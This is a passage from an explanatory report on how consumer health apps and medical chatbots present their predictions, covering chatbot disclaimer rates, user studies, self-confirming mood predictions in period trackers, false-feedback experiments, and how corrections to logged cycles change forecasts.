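| Named groups | "Less accurate if your cycles are irregular" | Whether to be more careful than other users | People may not know that they belong to the group |
| Reasons for this prediction | "Based on your last six cycles" | Which data to check | A wrong prediction can have convincing reasons |
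| Detail on request | A button that opens the test results | As much as the user wants to know | Many people will never press it |

Naming the groups for whom a model works badly takes almost no screen space, and it is probably most useful for skin apps, because people can see their own skin tone. It is less useful for sleep trackers. For example, Apple's earlier sleep algorithm did worse for people with interrupted breathing, but many of them don't know they have it.

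The reasons an app gives for a prediction are most useful when the user has information that the model doesn't. If a stress tracker gives a raised heart rate as its reason, someone who has just run for a bus can safely ignore the prediction. But if a skin app flags a mole because of an "irregular border", most users can't judge whether the border is irregular or how much that matters.

Apps can provide detail on request in several ways. In *What Do End-Users Really Want?*, Weitz, Zellner and André (2022) showed people three designs for a stress-monitoring app in an online survey. The first let users change an input, such as resting pulse, and see whether the classification changed from "stressed" to "not stressed". The second showed each input as a circle sized by its influence, which users could tap for more information. The third let users choose questions to ask the app about its prediction.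 Preferences depended on people's demographics and personality as well as on the type of explanation, so a single design is unlikely to suit everyone. Because the designs were mock-ups without a real model, the survey can't show whether any of them would help people spot a wrong classification.

### How often chatbots include a disclaimer

Several teams have counted the disclaimers in chatbots' medical answers, with very different results. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models from five companies 500 common health questions, three times each. They searched the answers for explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional or is not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025.

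The 2022 figure comes from only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and its rate varied widely by topic. The model added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but to only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions, where a mistake can be just as dangerous.

Sharma and colleagues also submitted mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photos, and they report that the share of images that got a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit their own results. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash included a disclaimer for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type. The average across the four 2025 models is about 10%, so the share still fell, but by much less than they report.

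*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. Reis and colleagues gave four models 227 real patient questions in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers advised seeing a medical professional. The results differ mainly because Sharma and colleagues deliberately didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. Both studies tested Grok 3. None of its answers to Sharma and colleagues' questions contained a disclaimer, but 89% of its answers to the patient questions recommended a medical visit without conditions, some of them urgently. The questions also differed, since Reis and colleagues used only descriptions of undiagnosed symptoms, for which a referral is a natural answer.

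Advice to see a doctor is more useful than a general disclaimer if it depends on the case, and the models' advice did to some extent. Only 15 of the 213 answers that recommended urgent care were replies to questions the human raters had classed as low in urgency. But for three of the four models, most answers to low-urgency questions also included advice to see a doctor, so people who ask these models about minor complaints may soon learn to ignore it.

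Later counts of disclaimers vary even more. In August 2026, *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reported disclaimers in 82.8% of text answers about low back pain but only 28% of answers involving images. Claude 4.5 Sonnet included one in every text answer and in none of its image answers. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, the late-2024 version of GPT-4o had added none to its answers about mammograms.

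The rate evidently depends on the topic, the wording of the question and the version of the model, so no single percentage applies to all chatbots. Newer models have also replaced most of those tested. Sharma and colleagues, like Reis and colleagues, sent their questions through developer interfaces, so they would have missed any permanent warning on the screen of the consumer app.

Putting disclaimers on the potentially harmful answers matters more than using many of them. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested the two models on ten invented eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, how often the answers to a case contained a disclaimer had almost no linear correlation with how often they were potentially harmful. Ten cases are very few, but if the pattern holds more widely, users would be no safer for taking more care when they see a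 disclaimer.

### What users say they want

For *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing* (2026), Eisner, Ball and colleagues interviewed 58 people in six areas of the United Kingdom about a planned system that would predict relapses from questionnaires and phone sensors. Participants wanted to know how often it would raise a false alarm or miss a relapse. They wanted to hear about its known limits before they started using it, and they wanted the people running it to admit errors promptly. Many also asked for a way to report wrong alerts.

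Most participants accepted that a new system would make mistakes, but they expected it to improve. One compared repeated false alarms to the boy who cried wolf. Another had stopped paying attention to a wearable's stress feature because it was wrong so often. This is one of the few reports of actual behaviour in these interviews. The relapse system was still hypothetical, and it would involve a clinical team, which most consumer apps don't have.

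Some people would rather not see a prediction. Coenen, Maerevoet and colleagues (2025), in *Requirements and Concerns of Individuals Remitted From Depression*, held focus groups with 17 people who had recovered from depression. Participants considered transparency about data use and predictions essential for trusting an app that detects early signs of relapse. But a considerable number didn't want any feedback on things like their mood or sleep, because they feared it would upset them. An app can meet both wishes by explaining in advance what it predicts and letting users switch the predictions off.

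Users of ordinary wellness apps seem less interested in how predictions work. *Users' Perceptions and Trust in AI in Direct-to-Consumer mHealth* is based on 21 interviews from 2022 with people who had used apps such as Flo, Headspace and Apple Health. Several said they didn't need to understand the reasoning behind a recommendation as long as it seemed reasonable, but they wanted to know which of their data it used and whether the company would sell those data. Many click through terms and conditions without reading them, so they suggested a few bullet points or a short video instead.

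Judging a recommendation by whether it seems reasonable works well for a suggestion to go to bed earlier but badly for an assessment of a mole, because "probably harmless" sounds reasonable whether or not it is true. The interviewees were also aged 20 to 36, and older people with more serious conditions might care more about the reasoning behind a recommendation.

Clinicians and developers add other demands. *A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth* combined its survey of 137 users in Bangladesh with the views of ten clinicians, six experts on explanations and four developers. It derived five requirements: checking by humans, visible steps of reasoning, personal context, suitable language and culture, and safeguards against too much or too little trust. All ten clinicians agreed that their own judgement should come before the app's output. That is little help to someone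 who is using an app because there is no doctor nearby.

In the survey, people who had completed an undergraduate degree trusted the apps less than current undergraduates did (3.14 against 3.66 out of 5). A degree may teach people to question such systems, as the researchers suggest, but graduates also tend to be older and may differ in other ways. The overall effect of education was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). The survey also didn't measure whether graduates were better at rejecting wrong suggestions, so their lower trust doesn't prove better judgement.

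The review by He and colleagues, which covers research up to March 2023, recommends explanations designed for lay people, measures to prevent excessive trust, and tests on a wider range of people. The reviewers took recommendations only from the studies' results and discussion sections, to avoid repeating mere opinions from the introductions. But recommendations in discussion sections often rest on what participants said they would like, so even a large number of them doesn't show that any has been tested.

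### What happens when people see the disclosure

The AI label alone can raise expectations. Costa Figueiredo, Ankrah and colleagues (2023), in *Powered by AI*, invented a fertility app called Kaya and had 298 people in the United States try a simulated version of it for about six minutes. Participants read a store page, logged made-up data and looked at a calendar and a temperature graph. Each of them saw one of three versions, chosen at random:

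- a basic version that didn't mention AI;
- a version that added terms such as "machine learning" and "smart algorithms" but explained nothing;
- a version that used the same terms and also explained which data the app used, how its predictions started and how it displayed uncertainty.

Participants expected both AI versions to be more accurate than the basic one, although the effect was small and no version made real predictions. The AI terms alone clearly raised expected accuracy for ovulation and the fertile window, but their effect for period dates was only borderline significant after correction for multiple comparisons. One participant wrote, "I trust it because KAYA uses AI which is scientific". A company can therefore make its app seem more accurate by changing a few words in the store listing.

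The version with the explanation raised expectations the most. It was also the only one that showed ovulation as a range of days, while the other two highlighted a single date. This offers companies only limited reassurance that a range won't make their apps look inaccurate, because participants saw the range and the explanation together. The range may have lowered expectations while the explanation raised them by more.

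The app's version made no significant difference to trust among people who wanted to track their periods or conceive. Among those who wanted to avoid pregnancy, people who saw the unexplained AI terms trusted the app more than people who saw the basic version. Only 52 participants had this goal, about 17 per version, so this result is uncertain. In their written answers, participants were still unwilling to use the app as their only contraception because a failure would have serious consequences, and this concern seems to have protected them more than the app's wording did.

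Some participants also believed that the predictions would be right if they entered their data honestly, a misunderstanding that an app could easily correct. One wrote that in that case "I have no doubt that the predictions will be correct". But cycles vary, so even a complete and accurate log can lead to a wrong date. Participants who knew that stress can delay a period were more sceptical, which suggests that a sentence about the body might keep expectations more realistic than a sentence about the algorithm would.

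The AI label seems to have the opposite effect when people compare the app with a human. Reis and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were more critical of medical advice labelled as AI-generated than of identical advice from human experts. In June 2026, *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* reported an experiment that attributed advice to a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. The label had small effects. It accounted for about 3% of the variation in how credible participants found the advice and about 1% of the variation in whether they thought the person in the scenario should take it, which is the measure closer to behaviour.

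A label that makes people trust every prediction more, or every prediction less, doesn't help them tell good predictions from bad ones. *But it sounded confident*, an experiment from July 2026, more directly tested whether people can tell the difference by varying the accuracy and tone of a chatbot's medical advice and whether it included a disclaimer. Participants generally recognized accurate advice and often noticed inaccurate advice, but they could miss errors, particularly when the condition was ambiguous or didn't seem risky.

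Tone made little difference in that experiment. Participants generally rated the chatbot as confident even when it used words like "might" and "possibly", which they apparently didn't take as a warning. This is a problem for any app that relies on such wording to express uncertainty. Disclaimers made people somewhat more willing to seek a second opinion, but the effect varied a lot between scenarios.

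*The Transparency Trap* (2026) also suggests that disclaimers have a limited effect. Participants read short paragraphs of advice about high-stakes decisions, under different disclaimer conditions. Across 378 responses, trust in the advice averaged 3.94 out of 5, and its perceived likelihood of being correct averaged 4.04. Participants rated the disclaimers' influence on them as moderate (3.25), though ratings varied widely between people. Such self-ratings are weak evidence, since people often don't know what influenced them.

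Explanations of how a model works may not be much more effective. In a 2025 experiment, covered below in the discussion of adjustable predictions, showing people the model's logic had no significant effect.

Reis and colleagues call the research on disclaimers inconclusive. They cite one study in which disclaimers had minimal effects on people's perceptions of AI-generated content, and another in which people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. They suspect that the type of disclaimer matters, because "AI can make mistakes" is very different from a warning that fits the case. That is plausible, but the health experiments described here did not isolate the effect of telling users a specific number, such as that about half of the people under 30 who get a blood pressure alert don't have high blood pressure.

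## What happens when an app predicts how its user feels?

To measure how often its mood predictions are right, a company has to compare them with what users log. But a user may have read the prediction first, and it may have changed how she felt or what she called the feeling. The app then looks more accurate than it is. Zhou and colleagues give the most detailed account of this in period trackers, based on 14 interviews and eight weeks of tracking themselves.

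### What the interviewees described

The interviewees were 25 to 34 years old, and all but one still used a tracker. Most guessed correctly which features used AI, and several had worked out that patchy logging makes predictions worse, but few were sure they were right. One trusted her app because it seemed right so often, "whether it's AI or if it's fake AI".

Another said that she noticed pain without the app, but that it had made her more aware of her mental symptoms. Some thought the app also influenced how they felt. One woman compared the predictions to a horoscope. When her app showed that she was ovulating, she expected her mood to worsen steadily for two weeks, which stressed her.

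The effect may occur without machine learning. One interviewee avoided mood predictions because a paper diary had made her think about how she ought to feel at each point in her cycle. An app probably makes this worse by reminding its users more often.

Four interviewees valued the predictions for confirming their bad moods. If a woman feels sad and sees that her period is due in a week, she has a reason for her sadness and may worry less about it. This helps her, but it can also make the app seem more accurate than it is. Someone who mainly checks the app when she feels bad will find many matches, because an app that predicts low moods in the two weeks before a period can match about half of all bad days by chance.

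When a mood prediction didn't match how they felt, interviewees mostly looked for the reason in themselves. Only two doubted the prediction. One ran several apps at once to see whether they agreed. The other had studied AI, although other interviewees with similar backgrounds voiced no doubts. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many of the 14 interviewees had ever noticed a mismatch, so it is unclear how small a minority these two were.

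In the most striking example, a woman felt sluggish on a day when her app said she was ovulating, which she took to mean that she should be happy. She wondered whether she was in a depressive phase. She is the same woman who changed her past period dates to make the mood predictions fit. Zhou and colleagues interpret such reactions as a tendency to over-rely on the predictions, which seems slightly too strong in her case, because she never concluded that she was happy after all. The app led her to think that her mood needed explaining, and she often explained it by the weather, bad food or a hangover.

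### Eight weeks of self-tracking

The four researchers then kept journals and took screenshots while using trackers that suited their bodies. One had regular cycles and had used Flo for seven years. Another had polycystic ovary syndrome (PCOS), a hormonal condition that often makes periods irregular, and used Clue and Stardust. The third was in perimenopause, the years before periods stop for good, and also used Clue. The fourth was past menopause, took hormones and used Balance.

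Three of the four experienced symptoms after an app had predicted them. The Flo user repeatedly got headaches, right after seeing the prediction or later that day, and began to wonder whether the app knew her body better than she did. The perimenopausal researcher had cramps about an hour after Clue predicted them and thought the app had drawn her attention to a sensation she might otherwise have missed. The researcher with PCOS had an energetic day after reading that she would and thought the prediction might have helped.

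Coincidence could explain some of this. If an app predicted headaches on ten days, and the user had a headache on one day in ten regardless of the predictions, the chance that at least one prediction would come true is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

The journals also show how predictions can affect what users log. The Flo user felt anxious one day and meant to log "anxiety", but Flo suggested "obsessive thoughts". She logged that instead because it was close enough and sounded more neutral. The researcher with PCOS noticed that she chose moods by the facial expressions on the icons rather than the words beneath them.

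Both of these researchers began logging only the moods they suspected were related to their cycles. This habit can mislead a model even if every entry is true. If a woman logs her bad moods before a period but leaves out the one after a quarrel at work, her log will show a link between bad moods and her cycle whether or not one exists.

### How a prediction confirms itself

These observations fit together into a loop:

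1. The app predicts irritability and shows the prediction, or offers "irritable" as a suggested log entry without labelling it as a prediction.
2. The user notices a mild irritability that she would otherwise have ignored, or she gives that name to a different feeling. She may also become irritable because she expects to.
3. She logs it.
4. The log now agrees with the prediction. She trusts the app more, and a model that learns from her logs becomes more likely to predict irritability at the same point in her next cycle.

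Flo tells users that it looks for patterns in the symptoms they log, but none of the four apps' makers reveals the details of its models, so it is unclear how strongly the logs affect later predictions. Even a fixed model would seem more accurate than it is, because the first three steps don't require the model to learn anything.

The effect can be large. Suppose a woman is irritable on a random 30% of days, and an app predicts irritability on days that it also picks at random. Its predictions should come true 30% of the time. But suppose that seeing a prediction makes her log irritability on 40% of the days when she otherwise wouldn't have. The share of predictions that come true is then:

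30% + (70% × 40%) = 58%

Her log shows irritability on 58% of the days with a prediction and 30% of the days without one. A company that checked its predictions against her log would conclude that the model had learned something about her, although the predictions were only guesses.

The log also can't show what happened in the second step. If the app drew her attention to a mild feeling, her log may be more complete than before. If she relabeled a different feeling to match the prediction, the log is wrong. If she became irritable because she expected to, the log is right, but the app caused the mood.

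Zhou and colleagues conclude that designers should be cautious with words like "accuracy" and "error" here, because a wrong prediction may become true. But the words still make sense if accuracy means how well the app predicts what the user would have felt without seeing the prediction.

The interviews and journals can't measure that. Many women get headaches or low moods at the same point in each cycle, and a model with seven years of logs may well predict them. The Flo user tried to separate the symptoms the app had suggested from those she would have had anyway, and couldn't. The researchers had also finished the interviews before they began tracking themselves, so they knew what effect to look for. The interviewees were volunteers from Nordic countries and Germany who described their experiences from memory, and almost none had given up on trackers.

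### Users whose bodies the model does not fit

The researcher with PCOS began the eight weeks with a period that her two apps described as "late", at one point by more than a month. Both apps kept using the word for most of the study, although she had set them to their irregular-period modes. She felt that it made her body seem faulty. She came to prefer Stardust, which sometimes used a neutral phrase instead, "This is cycle day 92". After 30 days, Stardust stopped mentioning lateness. She welcomed the change but found it confusing because the app didn't explain it.

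Even in its perimenopause mode, Clue kept predicting that the perimenopausal researcher's next period would start soon. She had no period during the eight-week study, so the app was wrong throughout. The researcher who used Balance had hoped to learn how her moods related to her hormones, but the app gave her no predictions.

A period is late only relative to a predicted date, and for someone with irregular cycles, the error is more likely to be in the prediction than in her body. An app could tell her, "Your period hasn't started yet. Our predictions are often wrong for irregular cycles." This wording matters because users in an earlier interview study, cited by Zhou and colleagues, blamed their own bodies for inaccurate cycle predictions.

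### Experiments with false feedback

Experimenters can isolate the effect of suggestion by assigning people feedback at random, regardless of their actual state. Any consistent difference between the groups must then come from the feedback.

*Premenstrual symptoms* (1977) describes an early experiment of this kind. The experimenters led some women to believe that they were premenstrual and others that they were between periods. The first group reported significantly more of several physical symptoms, such as water retention.

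Klebanov and Jemmott (1992), in *Effects of Expectations and Bodily Sensations on Self-Reports of Premenstrual Symptoms*, used a fictitious test of cycle phase to confirm that expectations affect the symptoms women report. They ran one experiment with 48 premenstrual women and another with 82 women, some premenstrual and some not. Women whose test result was "premenstrual" reported more symptoms. But women with a history of worse premenstrual distress also reported more symptoms when they really were premenstrual, whatever their test result. Suggestion therefore adds to real symptoms, and a tracker that predicts symptoms may be partly right.

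Suggestion may matter less for people with severe symptoms. *Using daily ratings to confirm premenstrual syndrome/late luteal phase dysphoric disorder* compared women randomly chosen to be told that the study was about the menstrual cycle with women who weren't told. Being told made no difference to the daily ratings of the 31 women with severe premenstrual symptoms. Among the 34 women who reported no such symptoms, it made the ratings follow the cycle slightly more closely, though most of the differences weren't significant. But knowing the topic of a study is a much weaker suggestion than reading that you will feel anxious today.

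A reminder can even improve a mood. Schnall, Abrahamson and Laird (2002), in *Premenstrual Syndrome and Misattribution*, studied women whose feelings depend strongly on bodily cues, such as those who feel happier when asked to smile. These women rated their moods as less positive in the premenstrual week unless the researchers had reminded them of their cycle stage. This is probably because a woman who attributes a bodily sensation to her cycle is less likely to experience it as a bad mood. The interviewees who used their trackers to make sense of their sadness may have benefited similarly. If so, "your period is due in five days" could help some of the same users whom "you will probably feel low today" would harm, but nobody seems to have compared the two messages.

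Sleep experiments come closer to what a wearable does. Semler and Harvey (2005), in *Misperception of sleep can adversely affect daytime functioning in insomnia*, gave 22 people with insomnia a motion sensor and a bedside display. On three mornings the display showed a sleep score of either 1 ("poor") or 4 ("good") out of 5. The score supposedly came from the sensor, but the researchers had fixed it in advance. The sensor recorded almost the same amount of sleep before both scores, 7.2 and 7.3 hours on average. After a poor score, participants reported more negative thoughts and more sleepiness. They also paid more attention to signs of tiredness and did more to cope with it, which could include cancelling plans. Semler and Harvey left out six people who hadn't believed the scores, and the average effect would probably have been smaller with them included.

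*Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (2018) reports a similar result from 63 people with insomnia, who received a false assessment of their sleep on a watch when they got up. By evening, those given bad feedback felt 0.79 standard deviations less alert than those given good feedback, and 0.55 standard deviations more sleepy and tired. Their performance on a vigilance test differed by only 0.12 standard deviations, which was not significant. Both sleep experiments compared good feedback with bad, so they can't show whether the bad feedback did harm or the good feedback helped.

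In *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022) emailed 54 self-described good sleepers one false sleep score each, either 92 or 22 out of 100. The score made no significant difference to their sleep diaries over the next week or to how agitated they felt at bedtime. This could mean that good sleepers are resistant to false feedback, but each person received only one score, and the study didn't measure daytime tiredness, where the insomnia experiments found their effects.

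The participants may not have been such good sleepers either. They averaged 9.28 on a standard sleep questionnaire, and Semler and Harvey treat any score above 5 on it as a sign of clinically significant trouble. Semler and Harvey's own participants, who all had insomnia, averaged 9.6.

*On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) reports the closest experiment for moods. Its 64 participants saw data from a skin sensor, which the system presented as a sign of being "stressed", as a sign of being "alert and engaged", or without interpretation. The interpretation significantly changed how participants judged their own emotions, even though they described ways of testing the system. Some overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had privileged access to their emotions. Such sensors pick up arousal, which is common to stress and excitement, so the same person could find either description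 plausible.

People seem to resist an app's predictions more when they are sure how they feel. *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025) describes a small field study of smartwatch users, who trusted themselves over the data when they were certain of their feelings. Even then, data suggesting they were doing worse than they felt sometimes worried them, and a few people felt that data more positive than their mood invalidated their negative emotions. Mood predictions therefore probably influence people most when they are unsure how they feel or why, and these may be the people who most often open an app to find out.

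### Changes that might weaken the loop

Zhou and colleagues propose several changes to period trackers but haven't tested any of them. The most promising is to have users log their feelings before they see a prediction. By contrast, Semler and Harvey didn't ask participants to record their own view of their sleep, because they wanted the false scores to be believable.

However, logging before seeing the prediction protects only that entry. Participants in the 2018 sleep experiment reported their symptoms immediately before they got the false feedback, and the feedback still affected how they felt for the rest of the day. A user who records how she feels in the morning and then reads that she will be irritable may be irritable by the afternoon, and she will probably remember the prediction the next morning.

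Another proposal is to replace suggested log entries with a list in the same order every day. Users might still tap the top options more often, but this bias would be the same on every day of the cycle, so it couldn't create a false link between moods and the cycle the way suggestions based on predictions can. Letting users write free text or create their own labels would also make someone less likely to log "obsessive thoughts" when she means anxiety, though such entries would be harder for a model to use.

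Zhou and colleagues also want apps to label suggested entries as AI predictions that may be wrong and to invite feedback on them. The label would be easy to add, but the feedback would be less useful as evidence of accuracy, because a user who has just read that she is irritable can no longer judge her mood independently. Giving feedback may also change how much she trusts the app, as discussed below under correction.

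Zhou and colleagues suggest that apps tell people who have irregular cycles or are in menopause that predictions may not be accurate for them, and let them turn predictions off. There is little reason to limit this option to them, since the interviewee who avoided mood predictions because of her paper diary had regular periods.

The most unusual proposal is an app whose predictions gradually fade out and return, so that users don't come to depend on them. Adding some randomness could also let the app measure how much its predictions influence users.

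### A test that withholds predictions at random

In such a test, the app would make and store a mood prediction every day, but chance would decide whether the user saw it. Every evening, whether or not it had shown the prediction, the app would ask her the same question about her mood, with the same options in the same order. The company would then compare four kinds of day. The percentages here are invented:

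| Days on which users log irritability | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| The app predicted irritability | 40% | 60% |
| The app did not predict it | 30% | 25% |

When users see the predictions, irritability is 35 percentage points more common on days when the app predicted it than on other days, which makes the model look very good. When the predictions are hidden, the gap is only 10 points, which reflects the model's real forecasting ability. The other 25 points come from suggestion, including 5 points that arise because users log less irritability when they see that the app hasn't predicted it.

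Two problems could spoil the comparison. A user who read on Monday that she would have a bad week will remember it on Tuesday, so the app should hide mood predictions for whole cycles rather than single days. People may also log less often when mood predictions are hidden, so the company should send everyone the same reminders and check how many days each group logs. The company should tell users in advance that the app will sometimes hide mood predictions. The app should keep showing period and fertility predictions, because people may rely on them to avoid or achieve pregnancy.

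The test would measure how much the predictions change what people log, which may differ from how much they change what people feel. For headaches, the app could also ask whether users took a painkiller, which is harder to imagine than a mild headache. Moods have no such check, but asking users to describe their mood in their own words before they see the list of options might show whether the predictions change that description or only the label they choose.

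A test needs about 95 days of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 40% and 60%. To detect the model's real forecasting ability, the difference between 30% and 40%, it needs about 350 days of each kind. Both figures assume that the days are independent, but days from the same person usually aren't, so a real test would need more. A woman whose app predicted irritability on ten days a month would need about 19 months to collect even the smaller number on her own. A company with a million users could collect enough data for both comparisons within two cycles.

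## What happens inside an app when a user corrects a prediction?

Companies' help pages often explain how a correction changes a user's stored data or the output she sees, but they rarely mention whether it changes the shared model. Users therefore usually can't tell whether their corrections help anyone else.

Most corrections that period trackers describe change stored data. When a user adds a forgotten period, the app saves the date and recalculates her forecasts but no one else's. It may recalculate only future dates. In Google's health app, a positive ovulation test moves the predicted fertile days and the next period but leaves past cycles as they were. If a user deletes a period she logged by mistake, the calendar still shows the predicted period for that cycle, and Google's help page has an entry about why a deleted period still appears.

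Correcting an output changes one result and whatever the app calculates from it. According to Oura's *Edit Bedtime and Wake-Up Time*, last updated in July 2026, adjusting a bedtime changes that day's sleep and readiness results. The wearer's recorded average body temperature can change too, because the body tends to be warmer while awake. Oura doesn't say that the correction helps the ring detect later bedtimes.

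The shared model changes last, if at all. Developers have to collect the corrections, retrain the model, test it and release a new version. *Power to the People*, by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, contrasts this slow cycle with "interactive" machine learning, in which the model changes slightly after each input and users can see the effect. It gives the example of film and music recommendations, which respond promptly to a "dislike".

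One person's correction hardly affects a model trained on data from thousands of people. *SkipTrack* (Duttweiler, Asokan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 664,461 cycles that iPhone users had recorded, averaging 30 days. Correcting one missed log, which splits a recorded cycle in two, would lower that average by about four seconds. But the researchers estimate that around 4% of the recorded cycles may hide a missed log. If each of these were really two cycles, correcting them all would lower the average by more than a day, which would affect forecasts even for women who never forget to log.

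An app can also seem to learn from a user even though its model is fixed. If the model averages her past cycles, correcting a date changes the average without changing how the model makes predictions. Flo tells users that its predictions become more precise as they log more periods and symptoms. That could be true whether or not their logs train the model shared by all users.

Even when a company improves its model, old results may not change. WHOOP's *Are you going to update my past data* explains that a new sleep algorithm applied to nights from 24 February 2025 onwards and that earlier nights kept their old scores. A user who had corrected those earlier nights would have seen no improvement in their scores from the new algorithm.

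### A forgotten period, step by step

Suppose a woman has recorded cycles of 28, 30, 29 and 57 days. They average 36 days, although three of the four were 30 days or shorter. The 57-day cycle is about twice her usual length, so she probably had a period in the middle and forgot to log it. If the app splits it into two cycles of 28.5 days, the average falls to 28.8 days.

An app shouldn't rely entirely on so few cycles. It can blend her average with the average of all its users, here 29 days:

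Forecast = *w* × her average + (1 − *w*) × population average, where *w* = *n* ÷ (*n* + 3)

Here *n* is the number of cycles she has recorded. The 3 means that the population average counts for as much as three of her own cycles. Her data therefore get half the weight after three cycles and 80% after twelve.

| | With the missed log | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cycles (days) | 28, 30, 29, 57 | 28, 30, 29, 28.5, 28.5 |
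| Her average | 36.0 | 28.8 |
| Weight on her average | 4/7 (57%) | 5/8 (62.5%) |
| Forecast | 33.0 | 28.9 |

If her last period began on 1 June, the forecast moves from 4 July to 30 June. Other predictions may move with it. Clue's *How are my predictions and averages calculated?* explains that the app estimates ovulation by counting back 13 days from the next predicted period. That rule would move her predicted ovulation from 21 June to 17 June, which could matter a lot to someone trying to conceive.

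She may not remember when the forgotten period began. *Role of nurses in managing menstrual health using mobile tracking* warns that people who log late may misremember. The date she enters doesn't change her average cycle length, because the five cycles still add up to 144 days, but it does affect how regular she appears. If the missing date creates two cycles of 28.5 days, the standard deviation across all five is 0.8 days. If it creates cycles of 26 and 31 days, the standard deviation is 1.9 days. An app that splits the long cycle evenly will therefore tend to show too narrow a range. Leaving the record uncorrected is much worse, since it gives a standard deviation of 14 days.

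Clue also offers a simpler correction, which is to hide an atypical cycle so that Clue ignores its length in future predictions. The user can reverse this later. Hiding the 57-day cycle would leave three cycles that average 29 days, and the forecast would be 29.0 days, practically the same as after the split. But if the woman really went 57 days without a period, hiding that cycle would remove the best evidence that her next cycle is hard to predict.

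If she does nothing, the error could affect Clue's predictions for about a year, because they use the last 12 cycles. Eleven cycles of 29 days and one of 57 average 31.3 days. The median, which is the middle value when the cycles are sorted by length, is much less sensitive to one bad entry. In the earlier example, it would be 29.5 days before the correction and 28.5 after it.

### Models that infer missed logs

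Software can look for missed logs even when users don't report them. In the data that Duttweiler and colleagues analysed, most recorded cycles were close to the median of 28 days, but there were small peaks at 56 and 84 days. One would expect peaks at two and three times the median if some users had skipped one or two logs.

*A generative, predictive model for menstrual cycle lengths* (Li, Urteaga and colleagues, 2021) describes a forecasting model that uses data from the whole population to help estimate each user's typical cycle length and how likely she is to skip logging. The model updates its forecast every day. If day 40 arrives without a logged period, the forecast allows for both a long cycle and a forgotten log.

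The researchers, two of whom worked at Clue, tested the model on 186,108 of the app's users. The model learned from ten cycles per person and predicted the eleventh. The table gives the root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives large misses extra weight.

| Method | Error on day 0 (days) | Error on day 40 (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the user's past cycles | 7.5 | 21.9 |
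| Model that assumes the next log won't be missed | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Model that allows for a missed log | 7.4 | 11.8 |

At the start of a cycle, the full model is barely better than a simple average. On day 40 it looks far better, but the simple average is a weak baseline by then because it still predicts a date that has usually passed. The second row is a fairer baseline, and comparing the full model with it suggests that allowing for missed logs reduces the error by 3 days.

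Even this may overstate the benefit to users. They want to know when they will next bleed, but the test data contain only the periods that people logged. The model's score therefore improves when it correctly predicts that someone will forget to log a period and that her next recorded one will come a month later.

The model's estimate of whether she has missed a log is probably more useful. Li and colleagues tested it on two simulated users with typical cycles of about 30 days. By day 40 without a log, the model put the probability of a missed log at about 80% for the user who had skipped logs before and about 50% for the user who never had. They suggest that apps use such estimates to alert people. Only the user might know whether she missed a log, so an app could ask her, "Did you have a period around the end of May?"

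The later model by Duttweiler and colleagues gives more weight to how regular each person's cycles are. In their example, a recorded cycle lasts 55 days. A woman whose other cycles lasted 28, 30, 29 and 32 days almost certainly missed a log, but it's much harder to tell for a woman whose other cycles lasted 24, 30, 46 and 28 days. A rough calculation, assuming normal distributions and a 4% chance, before considering its length, that any recorded cycle hides one missed log, gives a probability of practically 100% for the first woman and about 29% for the second.

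The model treats each recorded cycle length as a draw from a log-normal distribution, which allows for occasional very long cycles. The median of this distribution is the person's usual cycle length multiplied by *c*, the number of real cycles in the record. *c* is 1 for a normal record and 2 when one log was missed. The software estimates *c* together with the person's average and regularity.

In simulations, both this model and an earlier one by Li's team identified *c* correctly about 96% to 98% of the time. That may be less impressive than it sounds, since if only 4% of records had a missed log, a program that never flagged any would be right 96% of the time. The models' accuracy can't be checked on the real data because nobody knows which periods users forgot to log. The researchers also excluded people who reported PCOS, menopause or hormone use, so the 4% figure leaves out many of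 the people most likely to have long gaps between periods.

The simulations also show why software shouldn't treat its guesses as facts. The researchers compared their model with the common shortcut of guessing the missed logs first and then analysing the data as if the guesses were certain. With 5,000 simulated people, the shortcut's 95% ranges for one effect on cycle length never contained the true value, while the full model's did 94.5% of the time. An app should therefore mark a split it has inferred as uncertain until the user confirms it. The researchers note that their model can take a known value of *c*, so a confirmation could replace the guess. They built the model for research on cycle length and regularity, though, not to forecast anyone's next period.

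Some apps handle a missing log in other ways. Natural Cycles' *Can you miss a period?* explains that the fertility app waits for the next logged period, however long that takes, because technically a person only has longer cycles. This works for someone who didn't bleed, but it doesn't help someone who forgot to log. Flo sets a window in which the period could start, moves its prediction later within that window, and reports a delay only when the window ends.

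### What users can change in current apps

Period trackers let users edit the dates used to make a prediction but generally not the prediction itself. Clue's *Can I manually change my predictions?* says that users can't. Users can't edit Google's estimated fertile window either, but they can shift it by logging a positive ovulation test. A negative test doesn't change the window, and the app stops estimating it after more than two positive tests in a cycle.

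The same setting can do quite different things in different apps. Clue, Flo and Google Health all let users enter the length of their cycle:

- In Clue, a manual length takes priority over the app's own calculation, according to Clue's *How can I manually edit my cycle and period lengths?*, although some modes don't allow it.
- In Flo, the length is only one component of the calculation and doesn't directly change the prediction, according to Flo's *The app doesn't reflect the cycle duration I've specified*.
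- In Google Health, the length affects only the initial predictions, as Google explains.

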